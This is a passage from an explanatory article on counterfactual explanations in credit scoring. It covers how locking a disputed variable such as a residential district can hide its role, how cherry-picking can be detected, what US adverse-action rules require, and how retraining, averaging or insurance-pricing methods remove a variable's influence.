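Next the program tries pairs and triples of inputs, starting with the pairs that best predict each other. It changes one input and uses past records to predict a realistic value for the next. If similar applicants who earn €45,000 have typically been in their jobs for four years, it tries that combination, which also scores 10. It then picks the nearest of all the results that change the decision and look like real cases.

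UFCE predicts an input from the person's other known inputs, which can include a disputed variable such as the district. The district can therefore influence how many years in the job the program suggests, even though the district stays fixed and never appears in the explanation.

Suffian and his co-authors tested UFCE on 50 cases from a set of bank loan records, using a simple linear model. They compared it with DiCE and with Actionable Recourse, a program that finds the easiest permitted change for linear models. They simulated users instead of recruiting them, by allowing each numerical input to rise by between 20% and 100% of its median absolute deviation. A counterfactual counted as feasible if it changed the decision, resembled real cases and made enough use of the inputs on the user's list.

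| Method | Feasible, tightest limits | Feasible, loosest limits | Average over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFCE, one input changed | 16% | 38% | 26% |
| UFCE, two inputs changed | 36% | 88% | 60% |
| UFCE, three inputs changed | 60% | 96% | 82% |
| DiCE, given the same limits | 30% | 56% | 43% |
| DiCE, not given the limits | 8% | 16% | 13% |
| Actionable Recourse, not given the limits | 6% | 16% | 12% |

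The programs in the last two rows searched without the limits, and their results were checked against the limits only afterwards, so comparing them with UFCE is not fair. The fair comparison is with DiCE under the same limits, and UFCE did clearly better once it could change two or three inputs. On four further datasets, some version of UFCE again found the most feasible counterfactuals, though on one of them, about films, it led by only 18 to 17.

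These tests measure the effect of narrow ranges. They were run as if the user had agreed to change every input, so the figures don't show how often an explanation still holds without one important variable.

### Giving people control

Two recent studies give only limited support for the idea that people understand a model better when they can set the constraints themselves.

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online game in which players had to find a healthy diet for an invented alien by choosing ranges for the number of leaves from each of five plants. One group received counterfactual suggestions from UFCE, another from DiCE, and a control group received none. The analysis included 70 of the 101 people recruited.

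Both groups with explanations were better than the control group at identifying which plants mattered, but did not differ from each other. The UFCE group scored higher in the game than the DiCE group and found the suggestions it received easier to act on. But both programs used ranges set by the players, so the study can't show what the ranges add.

A 2026 laboratory study isolates that effect better. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour with a model whose inputs had letters instead of names. All the students could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that changed at random, and the third had sliders that made an input more or less likely to change, or excluded it.

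The sliders didn't help. Average scores for understanding were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random ones and 7.4 with sliders, and satisfaction was also similar. Students with sliders were more frustrated than the other two groups and rated their own understanding lower than students with fixed settings did. They excluded inputs in a third of all possible instances, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

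We can't infer much from this about a credit expert who wants to exclude the district, because the students had no knowledge of the field and no reason to object to an input called D. The expert already knows which variable to exclude and needs to set only one control. The study is more relevant to cases where an organisation gives refused applicants a full panel of sliders.

Alternatively, designers can set the constraints and let people talk to the system. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot for people at risk of heart disease. Their guidelines limit the counterfactual search to inputs that a patient could change and recommend fixed rules to remove advice that makes no medical sense. In a trial with 34 participants, people who had used chatbots before made better use of the explanations than novices.

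A diabetes model illustrates the need for such rules. A counterfactual program might advise an overweight young patient to exercise less. A rule can and should block this advice, because the patient might follow it. But the program suggests less exercise only if the model gives a lower risk to an otherwise similar patient who exercises less. The model will still do this after the rule removes the suggestion, and a doctor who sees only the filtered advice loses the best clue that something is wrong.

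Interactive constraints can also reveal such problems. Besides explaining single cases, the tool by Cheng and colleagues can examine a group by letting one input vary freely while the others stay within the ranges that define the group. In their example, a medical student suspects that a model will never predict diabetes for patients under 40 with low glucose. The tool finds counterexamples with a high body mass index, so she narrows the group. After further rounds, the remaining counterexamples have a blood pressure of zero, which probably means the value is missing.

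A lender could lock the district to produce advice for the applicant, or use the same controls to lock every other variable and repeat the single-variable test. The expert can keep the result of that test on file.

### When no permitted change is enough

A constraint can leave no counterfactual explanation to give. At the tightest limits in the UFCE experiment, even the version that changed three inputs found no feasible counterfactual for 20 of the 50 cases. The program doesn't try every combination, so it may have missed some.

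With an additive rule like the lender's, we can test whether changes to the permitted inputs could reverse a refusal by setting each one to its most favourable allowed value and checking whether the score reaches the threshold. If the refused applicant can't expect to earn more than €44,000 and has a contract that ends in a year, the best possible score is 8.8 + 4 − 3 = 9.8, and the lender would still refuse. But a change of address alone would raise today's score to 11. The disputed variable is therefore the only one that could change the decision, and a constrained explanation can't offer the applicant a way to get approved.

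When the search finds no counterfactual, the tool by Cheng and colleagues displays the failed attempts in grey, while the interface that Kölmel and colleagues used shows an error message saying the settings are too restrictive. That message is reasonable in a learning exercise, but a credit expert could easily take it as a reason to relax the limits on income or time in the job until the program gives some advice. It would be better to check whether unlocking the disputed variable produces a counterfactual. If it does, the expert has found a refusal that depends on the district and that the applicant has no other way to reverse.

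Where permitted changes do exist, they may be larger. A constraint only removes options from the search, so the nearest remaining counterfactual can never be closer than the nearest one overall. If a change of address has a distance of 0.3, the distance to the refused applicant's nearest option rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the lender locks the district. In practice, this increase means waiting two years for a loan.

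### Changes that do not persuade a reviewer

So far, the model's output has been treated as final. In many organisations, though, a person reviews the score and makes the final decision, so an applicant may do exactly what the explanation suggested and still be unsuccessful.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, study this problem. They write the final decision as

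y(x) = g(x, f(x))

where f(x) is the model's output and g is the judgement of an expert panel that sees both the case and the output. A counterfactual is useful only if it changes the panel's decision as well as the model's. They call one that changes only the model's output adversarial, a term from research on inputs designed to fool models.

Suppose the refused applicant waits two years and returns with a score of 10. A reviewer who knows that the applicant's employer is about to close may still refuse. But if the reviewer thinks the disputed variable, the district, should not count, they would have approved the original application, and the applicant did not need to wait.

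Leemann and colleagues ran experiments with data on law students, German borrowers, home-equity loans and criminal defendants. They simulated the panel with a program that compared each case with others in a separate set of data, using only some of the inputs, and took a majority vote among the five most similar. If the panel said no, the simulated applicant increased the suggested change by 10% and tried again, up to five times. For our applicant, two extra years would become 2.2, then 2.42, and about 3.2 by the last attempt.

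Some methods designed to fool models often produced more persuasive changes than the standard counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues. The standard search looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, so it stops just past the threshold, where a small disagreement between the model and the panel is enough to undo the result. The attack methods tend to go further past the threshold, which makes their suggested changes larger but leaves a margin for such disagreement.

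They also tried to make the search favour changes that a panel would care about. For a proposed change δ, they measured the part that falls on inputs relevant to the true outcome:

NADV₂(δ) = Σ |δᵢ| over relevant inputs ÷ √(Σ δᵢ² over all inputs)

For a linear model, they showed that the expected value is highest if the penalty for changing each input is proportional to |β̂ᵢ| / pᵢ, where β̂ᵢ is the model's weight for the input and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the input is relevant. Inputs that are probably irrelevant get a larger penalty, so the search avoids changing them.

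These costs helped only slightly, and on the law-student data the differences were not statistically significant. The quality of the model mattered more. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the models' accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants tended to need more attempts to persuade the panel. Training models to resist small manipulations of their inputs also helped, most clearly on the law-student data.

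A simulated panel that votes by similarity is a crude stand-in for loan officers, and these experiments didn't involve a disputed variable. Still, locking the district changes the costs in the search, as the experiments did. If even costs chosen to suit the panel made little difference, a lock is unlikely to resolve a disagreement between the model and the people who review its decisions.

### Feature attributions with a variable left out

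A counterfactual explanation remains true when it is constrained to leave out the disputed variable. Under the lender's model, five years in the job would have been enough for approval, whether or not the explanation mentions the district. Feature attributions account for the whole score, so omitting the district can leave part of the score unexplained.

In the earlier example, the average score was 13.4, and the refused applicant's shares were −1 for income, −2 for years in the job and −2.4 for the district. If a third of applicants lived in the district instead of a fifth, the district's share would be −3 × (1 − 1/3) = −2, although the applicant's score would be the same.

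The obvious way to leave the district out is to delete its line. The remaining shares then bring the score down from 13.4 to 10.4, which is above the threshold, so the list adds up to an approval even though the applicant was refused. A typical refusal letter, however, gives the main reasons without any numbers. Time in the job would become the first reason listed, and the applicant could not tell that something was missing.

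The lender could restore the total by moving the missing 2.4 points to another input. Income is the natural choice if people in the district earn less than others. Income's share becomes −3.4, and the list adds up to 8 again. Raising the applicant's income by €5,000, to the average, would add one point, for a score of 9, and the lender would still refuse the loan. But the new list implies that the same raise would add 3.4 points and secure it.

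This can happen unintentionally. Suppose residents of the district earn €25,000 on average and everyone else €50,000, incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, and time in the job is unrelated to either income or district. An analyst explains the lender's scores by fitting a linear model to them, using only income and time in the job. The best fit gives each €10,000 of income a weight of 2.3 instead of 2, because income now also acts as a proxy for the district. The fitted model also gives the refused applicant a score of 10.25, so it doesn't reproduce the refusal it is supposed to explain.

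A more careful approach compares the applicant with others from the same district. With the same incomes, their average score is 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. Starting from 7, the applicant's income adds 3 and time in the job subtracts 2, giving the correct score of 8. Every number is right and the district has no line of its own. But income, which counted against the applicant in the original list, now counts in the applicant's favour, and the starting figure now includes the district penalty. Labelling that figure accurately, as "average score of applicants from your district", would put the district back into the explanation.

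## What an explanation must say when the model still uses the variable

The lender can truthfully tell the refused applicant that five years in the job would have been enough to get the loan. This is sound advice, but most people would also read it as the reason for the refusal, and it would mislead them because it leaves out the district penalty. An applicant who doesn't know about the penalty has no reason to ask or complain about it.

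*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose lender tells her that €10,000 more income and two more years of work would have got her a loan. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. The lender never tells her that it would have approved her first application if she had been a man, and she will probably never find out.

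### The choice of what to mention

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups counterfactual explanations with the lists of main reasons that US lenders send to refused applicants. Both are designed to mention only a few inputs, because a model can have a very large number of them and explaining them all would overwhelm the reader.

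A list of main reasons shows people what counted against them, which they deserve to know even if they can't use it, whereas a counterfactual shows them how to get a different result. A program that builds counterfactuals by looking for the easiest change can therefore hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race, which nobody can change, and leave the person believing that the outcome was under their control.

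In practice, the lender decides what to leave out of an explanation. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a new and largely unchecked power. Neither the law nor the technical proposals settle which inputs an explanation may include or how to compare the difficulty of changing different inputs, so the lender can settle these questions in its own interest. For example, a counterfactual for a loan must assume a target interest rate, and the lender can choose the rate that earns it the most. An applicant who follows the advice may never find out that different changes would have led to a cheaper loan.

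Leaving inputs out of the letter can also make its advice wrong, because the advice holds only as long as those inputs stay the same. Suppose the refused applicant learns only that an income of €50,000 would be enough, and takes a new job at that salary. Time in the job falls to zero, and the score becomes 10 + 0 − 3 = 7, which is lower than before. Or suppose an applicant outside the district scores 9, learns that one more year in the job will be enough, and then moves into the district to save on rent. A year later the score is 10 − 3 = 7.

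Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose, at a minimum, how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Disclosing the method would probably help experts more than applicants. A credit expert who read "We looked for the nearest change, excluding changes of address" would know what to test next, but many applicants would miss its significance.

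### Disagreement between counterfactual methods

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) examined how much choice a provider has. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and a neural network on each of 40 datasets. They then explained 200 decisions by each model using ten counterfactual programs, SHAP and Anchors, which produced 192,000 explanations.

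In one example from census records, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow working in local government would earn less than $50,000. Two programs changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. A third changed her sex, age, marital status and education, among other things, and produced a record of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who is listed as a wife. Each set of changes reverses the prediction, so each is a correct counterfactual.

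On average, at least one of the ten programs left out a given input 99.6% of the time, and for the census records the figure was 100%. Someone who can choose among the programs can therefore keep almost any input out of an explanation. Getting a particular input into an explanation is harder. On average, at least one program included a given input 62% of the time for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks, with individual datasets ranging from about 20% to 100%.

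The 99.6% is less surprising given that it covers all inputs, including those that barely affect the decision. One program changed only about 15% of the inputs on average, so it alone left out the other 85%. The inputs that could not be left out are more informative. For the random forest trained on a diabetes dataset with eight inputs, the figure was 98%, or about one unavoidable input for every six patients. The predictions presumably depended most on these inputs.

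Programs with similar purposes also gave different explanations. DiCE and one version of a program called NICE both look for small changes, but on average more than half of the inputs that either one changed did not appear in the other's explanation. The type of model made almost no difference.

Practitioners can omit a variable from an explanation without meaning to hide it. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, 2024) reports that they often settle disagreements between explanations by ad hoc rules of thumb. Brughmans and colleagues describe earlier interviews from the same line of research, in which 84% of practitioners said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work, and they tended to use whichever method they knew best. So if a credit expert finds the district missing from a letter, a colleague did not necessarily hide it. But an unintentional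 omission leaves the applicant no better informed than a deliberate one. Brughmans and colleagues expect recipients to accept a counterfactual readily as the reason for a decision, because following it does change the outcome. That is plausible, but their experiments compared explanations and did not involve recipients.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues offer a formal definition of improper selection. It starts from all the explanations that a procedure could produce for a person, x:

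E(x) = { A_f(x) : f ∈ F, A ∈ M }

F is the set of models considered, M is the set of explanation methods, and A_f(x) is the explanation that method A produces for model f. A utility function, u(x, e), scores each explanation, e, for example by how few inputs it changes. A fixed rule breaks any ties, so the explanations can be ranked from best to worst. An explanation is cherry-picked if

rank_x(e) > 1

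A provider cherry-picks when it gives one explanation although its procedure could have produced another that was better by the procedure's own criterion. Alice's lender did this. It had said it preferred explanations that change fewer inputs, but it gave her one that changed both her income and her years of work when it could have given her one that changed only her gender.

Under this definition, the same letter to an applicant can be cherry-picked or not, depending on the lender's procedure. In the lending example, the distances were 0.3 for a change of address, 0.5 for two more years in the job and 1 for €10,000 more income. If the procedure is to report the nearest change, a letter about time in the job is cherry-picked, because a change of address is nearer. If the procedure first holds the address fixed, time in the job is the nearest remaining change, and the letter is not cherry-picked.

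The definition therefore identifies lenders that depart from their own procedure. Hinns and colleagues assume that the procedure is sound, leaving that question to each field, and do not address whether it is fair. A lender can adopt a policy of locking the disputed variable, follow it exactly, and still mislead every applicant from the district.

### What an outsider can detect

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking. They used the census data, a random forest and DiCE, and simulated a provider that kept sex, relationship and marital status out of its explanations without disclosing this.

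An auditor with full access can rerun everything, using the code, the model, the stated criterion and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). When the stated criterion was closeness to the original case, checking ten cases was enough to show that some explanations were not the best available. When it was the number of inputs changed, checking ten cases revealed nothing, because many explanations tied. In a sample of 100 cases, eight exposed the selection. An auditor should therefore require a criterion that produces few ties and check far more than ten cases.

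Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. The provider may have tried other procedures first and not reported them.

An auditor with partial access may not have the seeds, or the model may be private. The auditor can then look for signs that the explanations are worse than they should be, but these signs are unreliable. The researchers varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times, and each time generated explanations with and without the restriction on sensitive inputs. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted explanations changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because this version of DiCE stops at the first change that works, so ruling out some inputs can lead it to an explanation that changes fewer of them.

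An auditor who has only the explanations can do very little. Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible if the model and the method could be anything, because the auditor can never rule out a better explanation. Detection is possible in some cases if the auditor knows that the model is simple, as bank scorecards often are. Suppose two applicants who know that their lender adds up points compare their refusal letters. Both earn €40,000, but the one outside the district would need two years in the job and the one inside would need five, so something missing from both letters must account for the three-year difference.

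These experiments used one dataset and one family of search programs, so the 25 in 100 is not a general rate. They show how hard it is to prove that a provider selected an explanation. An expert with an objection seldom needs that proof, because the single-variable test can show that the decision depended on the variable. Hinns and colleagues recommend that each industry agree on standard procedures, with seeds fixed in advance, so that providers have fewer options to choose from. For disputed variables, the standard would also have to specify what a provider must disclose when it locks an input.

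### The US rule on reasons for refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, these reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". This applies even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

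The commentary describes two acceptable ways to identify the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. For the refused applicant, the shortfalls equal the SHAP shares calculated earlier, and the largest is 2.4 points, for the district.

The other method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose they earn €39,000 on average and have three years in the job, and a fifth of them live in the district. Their average score is 7.8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.2. The applicant is slightly ahead on income, level on time in the job, and 2.4 points behind on the district. The district ranks first by either method, and by the second it is the only factor on which the applicant falls short. A notice that gave only time in the job would leave out a principal reason, even if its advice was useful.

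The rule requires less detail than a counterfactual provides. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Likewise, a lender could probably give "place of residence" as a reason without telling the applicant that they would have got the loan at another address.

The notice also doesn't cover every variable on which a decision depends. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but in a model with 50 inputs, a disputed variable might rank tenth and still lower a score from a passing 10 to a failing 9.9. The reasons must also relate only to factors the system scored, so if the lender replaces the district with commute distance as a proxy, the notice will list commute distance.

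Human review changes what the notice must say only in some cases. If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score falls in a grey area and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

These provisions were still in the commentary on the agency's website in late August 2026, after a major revision of Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the revision took effect on 21 July 2026 and made three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most relevant change removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a seemingly neutral criterion because of its effect on a protected group. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise such liability. The other two changes narrowed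 the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the revision in federal court on 29 October 2026.

In May 2025, the CFPB also withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), its guidance on lenders whose complex algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying the reasons for a refusal. But the commentary makes no exception for complex models.

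Under the revised regulation, an applicant can no longer rely on the penalty's effect on a particular ethnic group. But if the district is a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must still name it, because the duty to disclose applies whether or not using the factor is lawful.

### Actionable advice as a case for omission

The best argument for leaving the district out is that refused applicants need advice they can act on. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, and that several varied explanations may help people more. A letter that begins with the applicant's address could convince them that nothing else will help, or push them into an expensive move. The US notice rule was also meant to educate applicants. According to the legislative history quoted by Barocas and colleagues, refused applicants were expected to benefit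 from learning about problems such as a recent change of job.

This is a good argument for choosing the advice carefully. It doesn't justify withholding the reason, since a letter has room for both.

The argument also assumes that the lender knows what applicants can change. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders usually don't, and that they would have to intrude on people's private lives to find out. A tenant whose lease ends next month may find it easier to move than to wait two years. If the lender leaves the district out of the explanation because "people can't change where they live", it decides for the tenant that moving isn't an option.

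Lenders may object that naming the district will encourage people to give a relative's address or help competitors copy the model. The address problem is a real risk, but the US rule already requires lenders to disclose any principal reason despite that kind of risk. The concern about copying is a stronger objection to letting applicants run unlimited tests than to naming one factor.

### A two-part explanation

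The lender can meet both needs by stating separately what decided the case and what the applicant can change. The first part comes from testing the model with the disputed variable free to change, and the second from a search with it locked. For the refused applicant, the letter might read:

> You scored 8 points, and we approve applications that score 10 or more. Your address took 3 points off your score. With the same income and the same time in your job, but an address outside the district, you would have scored 11 and we would have approved the loan. If you stay at your present address, you could reach 10 points with an income of €50,000 and at least three years in your current job, or with an income of at least €40,000 and five years in your current job. If you change jobs, your time in the job starts again from zero.

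The first part reports the points lost because of the district and the result of the single-variable test, both of which the lender can verify. It doesn't mean that the district was the only cause, since a higher income would also have changed the decision, as the second part shows.

The wording has to match the result of the test. For the resident who earns €20,000 and has three years in the job, the first part should state that the address took off 3 points but that the lender would have refused the loan even without that deduction, with a score of 7. The second part would give an income of €50,000 or nine years in the job.

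Separating the two parts matters most when the second contains no advice. A constrained search finds none for the applicant who can't expect to earn more than €44,000 and whose contract ends in a year, but the first part still gives this applicant a reason to ask for a review.

If the law forbids using the district, the first part is an admission of a violation, and the lender should make the decision again without the district.

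### Explanation cards

The conditions in the second part of the letter, such as "at least three years in your current job", follow Günther and colleagues' proposal for explanation cards. These cards add plain statements about how far an explanation holds and what readers can conclude from it. The provider has to establish these limits before issuing the card, so applicants don't have to guess them.

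For a counterfactual, x_C, one question is whether going further than the advice still works. In the simplest case, this means checking that

f(x_C + λe_j) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where e_j stands for an increase in input j alone. The lender's rule passes for both income and time in the job, because more of either always adds points. With a more complicated model, an applicant who saved more than the suggested amount might be refused again.

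The advice may also stop working if other inputs change slightly. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the model approves everyone within some range on either side of it. Five years in the job with an income of €40,000 gives exactly 10 points, so any cut in pay would lead to a rejection and the counterfactual is not stable. Six years would give 11 points and leave room for income to fall to €35,000. A lender required to fill in a card would have to state the condition, as the letter does, or recommend a safer target.

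Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit records, says that a refused applicant should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks, and that this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It lists housing and other credits as having no influence on the prediction, and says that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision. A lender whose model uses the district could not truthfully list it on such a card as having no influence.

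But a card can still mention a disputed variable without explaining its role. The sample also states that similar applicants under 26.5 receive the same refusal and advice. This suggests that the model may treat people above that age differently, yet the card gives lack of savings as the only reason for the refusal. An expert who objects to the use of age would still need to change the applicant's age and run the model again to check whether it matters.

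## Computing the decision without the variable

To remove the district penalty, and not just tell the refused applicant about it, the lender has to compute the score differently. It has four main options. It can keep the model and enter the same district for everyone. It can retrain the model on past records without the district column. It can keep the model, score each applicant once for every possible district, and average the results. Or it can switch to another model that is about as accurate and doesn't need the district.

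### Three scores for one applicant

We can compare the first three options by treating the score as an expected value, meaning the average result, on the lender's points scale, of past loans to people with the same inputs. People with the refused applicant's income and job tenure average 8 points if they live in the district and 11 if they don't. We assume that a third of all applicants live in the district, but that two thirds of applicants with this income and job tenure do.

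| Method | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | actual address | 8 | Refuse |
| Same value for everyone | "outside the district" | 11 | Approve |
| Averaging | 2/3 × 11 + 1/3 × 8 | 10 | Approve |
| Retraining | 1/3 × 11 + 2/3 × 8 | 9 | Refuse |

Of the three replacements, only retraining still leads to a refusal. It also harms people the original model approved. An applicant from outside the district with the same income and tenure as the resident used to score 11 and now scores 9, because the retrained model gives them both the same score. Retraining has spread the district penalty to everyone whose other inputs resemble those of residents.

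### Where the difference comes from

Let μ(x, a) be the expected result for someone with permitted inputs x and value a of the disputed variable, A. With enough data, a flexible model trained without A to minimise squared error tends towards the average result for everyone with inputs x. That average combines the results for each value of A, weighted by how common the value is among those people:

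retrained score = Σ μ(x, a) P(a given x)

Averaging uses the same expected results but different weights:

averaged score = Σ μ(x, a) P*(a)

The weights P* are the same for everyone and usually equal the shares in the whole population. By contrast, P(a given x) is an estimate of the disputed variable from the other inputs. This estimate arises in the retrained model without anyone programming it in, because it makes the predictions more accurate.

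For a yes-or-no variable, subtracting one formula from the other leaves a simple product:

retrained − averaged = [μ(x, yes) − μ(x, no)] × [P(yes given x) − P*(yes)]

For the applicant, this is −3 × (2/3 − 1/3) = −1. The two methods agree if the variable makes no difference once the other inputs are known, or if the other inputs carry no information about it.

Entering one value for everyone amounts to averaging with all the weight on that value. In this lender's model, entering "outside the district" has the same effect as a rule overlay (a hand-written rule applied to the model's output) that gives residents back their three points.

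One weakness of averaging is that it needs a reliable μ(x, a) for every combination of inputs, including rare ones. If hardly anyone earning €100,000 lives in the district, the model's score for such a person is mostly extrapolation, but averaging gives it the same weight as it would a well-supported score.

### How retraining creates proxies

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires a proxy to be associated with the protected attribute and to influence the output. An input that correlates with the district but has no weight in the model is therefore harmless unless retraining gives it weight.

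Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, demonstrate this with a loan's interest rate. Clerks charge a base rate minus an amount for salary, and then discriminate by subtracting an amount, z, that is higher for white applicants. Postcode has no effect on the rate, but its correlation with race is r. With all the variables on a standard scale and salary unrelated to the other two, a model fitted without race learns

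rate = base − salary − r × postcode

When the analyst fits the model without race, it assigns part of race's effect to postcode, even if the two have no causal link. The weight on postcode grows with its correlation with race. If the analyst instead fits the model with race included and then averages over race, the weight on postcode stays at zero.

The shift in weight can also serve as a test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes adding race to the regression and checking how the weights on the other variables change. Here the weight on postcode would move from −r to zero. The US Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic in 2007 to insurance scores based on credit records. A weaker check is to try to predict race from the other inputs. If race can be predicted, those inputs could act as proxies, but this doesn't show how far a particular pricing model uses them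 that way.

Deleting proxies one at a time can increase disparity. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two inputs together acted as a proxy for group membership. Removing one of them and refitting the model raised the paper's measure of disparity from 14.0% to 24.8%. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) instead presents a method that searches the whole regression for proxies and lets the user exempt one input whose use is justified, which for a lender would probably be income.

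Averaging over the district also does not remove the district's effect on other inputs. One version of the lender's rule, for example, deducts one point for every 10 km of commuting. Grabowicz and Perello's method corrects the affected input before computing the score, by subtracting the effect of the applicant's own district and adding back the average effect across all applicants. If living in the district adds 20 km and a third of applicants live there, a 30 km commute for an applicant from the district becomes 30 − 20 × (1 − 1/3), or about 16.7 km. The score rises from 8 to about 9.3. But the lender has to know each applicant's district to make the correction, and a strict ban on using the variable might not allow that.

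### Resetting the threshold

Removing a variable can change everyone's score, so the approval threshold may need to change too. Entering "outside the district" for every applicant removes a three-point penalty for a third of them, which raises the average score by one point. If the threshold stays at 10, the lender will approve more loans. Averaging instead keeps the average score the same in this model.

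The scores of 11 and 10 in the table differ only because, under the lender's additive rule, entering "outside the district" gives every applicant exactly one point more than averaging does. A threshold of 11 with the first method therefore approves the same people as a threshold of 10 with averaging. No single threshold makes the retrained model approve the same people as either method, because the size of its deduction depends on the applicant's other inputs.

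Past data can't determine what the level should be. In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019) consider records in which each decision is the sum of a fair part and an unfair addition that depends on the protected attribute. They choose the averaging weights that best fit the records, and prove that with enough data this recovers the fair part up to a constant. The constant depends on the unfair addition, which nobody observes separately. For instance, a gap of three points between residents and others could arise because the lender penalised residents or because it favoured everyone else, and the records can't distinguish the two.

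The paper calls the constant practically irrelevant because it affects everyone equally. That is true when applicants are only ranked, but with a fixed threshold, one point can decide whether someone gets a loan. The lender therefore has to choose the level openly, for example by deciding how much total risk it will accept.

### Insurance prices

Actuaries have developed these ideas furthest, because EU law prohibits insurers from using gender to set prices. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the price based on all the information the "best-estimate price", the retrained price the "unawareness price", and the averaged price the "discrimination-free price".

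Suppose that an insurer covers equal numbers of sports cars and small cars, and that half of its drivers are men:

| Car | Expected claims, men | Expected claims, women | Share of men | Retrained price | Averaged price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | €900 | €600 | 80% | €840 | €750 |
| Small car | €500 | €400 | 20% | €420 | €450 |

A woman with a sports car has expected claims of €600 but pays €840 under retraining, largely because most drivers of her car are men. Averaging lowers her price to €750.

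The averaged prices also bring the insurer less than the expected claims, €600 per driver instead of €630, because most of the men drive the car for which being a man adds most to the claims. Lindholm and colleagues allow other weights for this reason. A weight of 65% on men gives prices of €795 and €465, which average €630 and still don't depend on how many men drive each car.

The law doesn't always require this step. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) notes that EU guidelines permit true risk factors that correlate with gender. If the type of car really affects claims, the €840 price may be lawful. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives an example of a broader rule, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers family medical history as well as genetic tests so that insurers can't use one to estimate the other.

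An insurer can't average over a protected characteristic that it has never recorded, but the network designed by Lindholm and colleagues needs the characteristic for only some customers. It takes the permitted inputs, produces a separate price for each group, and learns to predict the characteristic where it is missing. On artificial data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many records lacked the characteristic, it did much better than a network trained only on the complete ones.

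Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, assume that even the available records contain deliberate errors to protect privacy. The insurer holds the permitted inputs and the claims, while a trusted third party holds the altered characteristics. Suppose each record has an 80% chance of giving the driver's sex correctly, and 56% of the records list a man. The true share of men, p, then satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.56, so p is 60%, even though any single record may be wrong. Similar corrections let the third party estimate a price for each group and return the weighted average, without telling the insurer anyone's sex.

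The result depends on knowing the error rate. If the third party wrongly believed that 90% of the records were correct, it would put the share of men at 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also develop a method for an unknown error rate.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, use a different definition of removal. They require that a tiny proportional change in the protected variable, D, should not change the price:

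lim [price with D(1 + ε) − price with D] / ε = 0, as ε approaches 0

To achieve this, they change the probabilities used to calculate the price, keeping them as close as possible to the originals. They also keep expected claims the same for each set of permitted inputs, so that premiums still cover losses. A proportional change makes little sense for a category such as sex, so they first replace it with a continuous variable clustered around the category values. With several protected variables, it may be impossible to meet the condition for all of them at once. In that case, they solve the problem for each variable separately and merge the answers.

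Because the method keeps expected claims the same, an insurer that charges exactly the expected claim would still charge sports-car drivers €840, the same price as under retraining. The method can change a price only if the price includes something beyond the expected claim, such as a margin for unusually large losses. The method wouldn't satisfy an expert who objects to inferring a driver's sex from the car.

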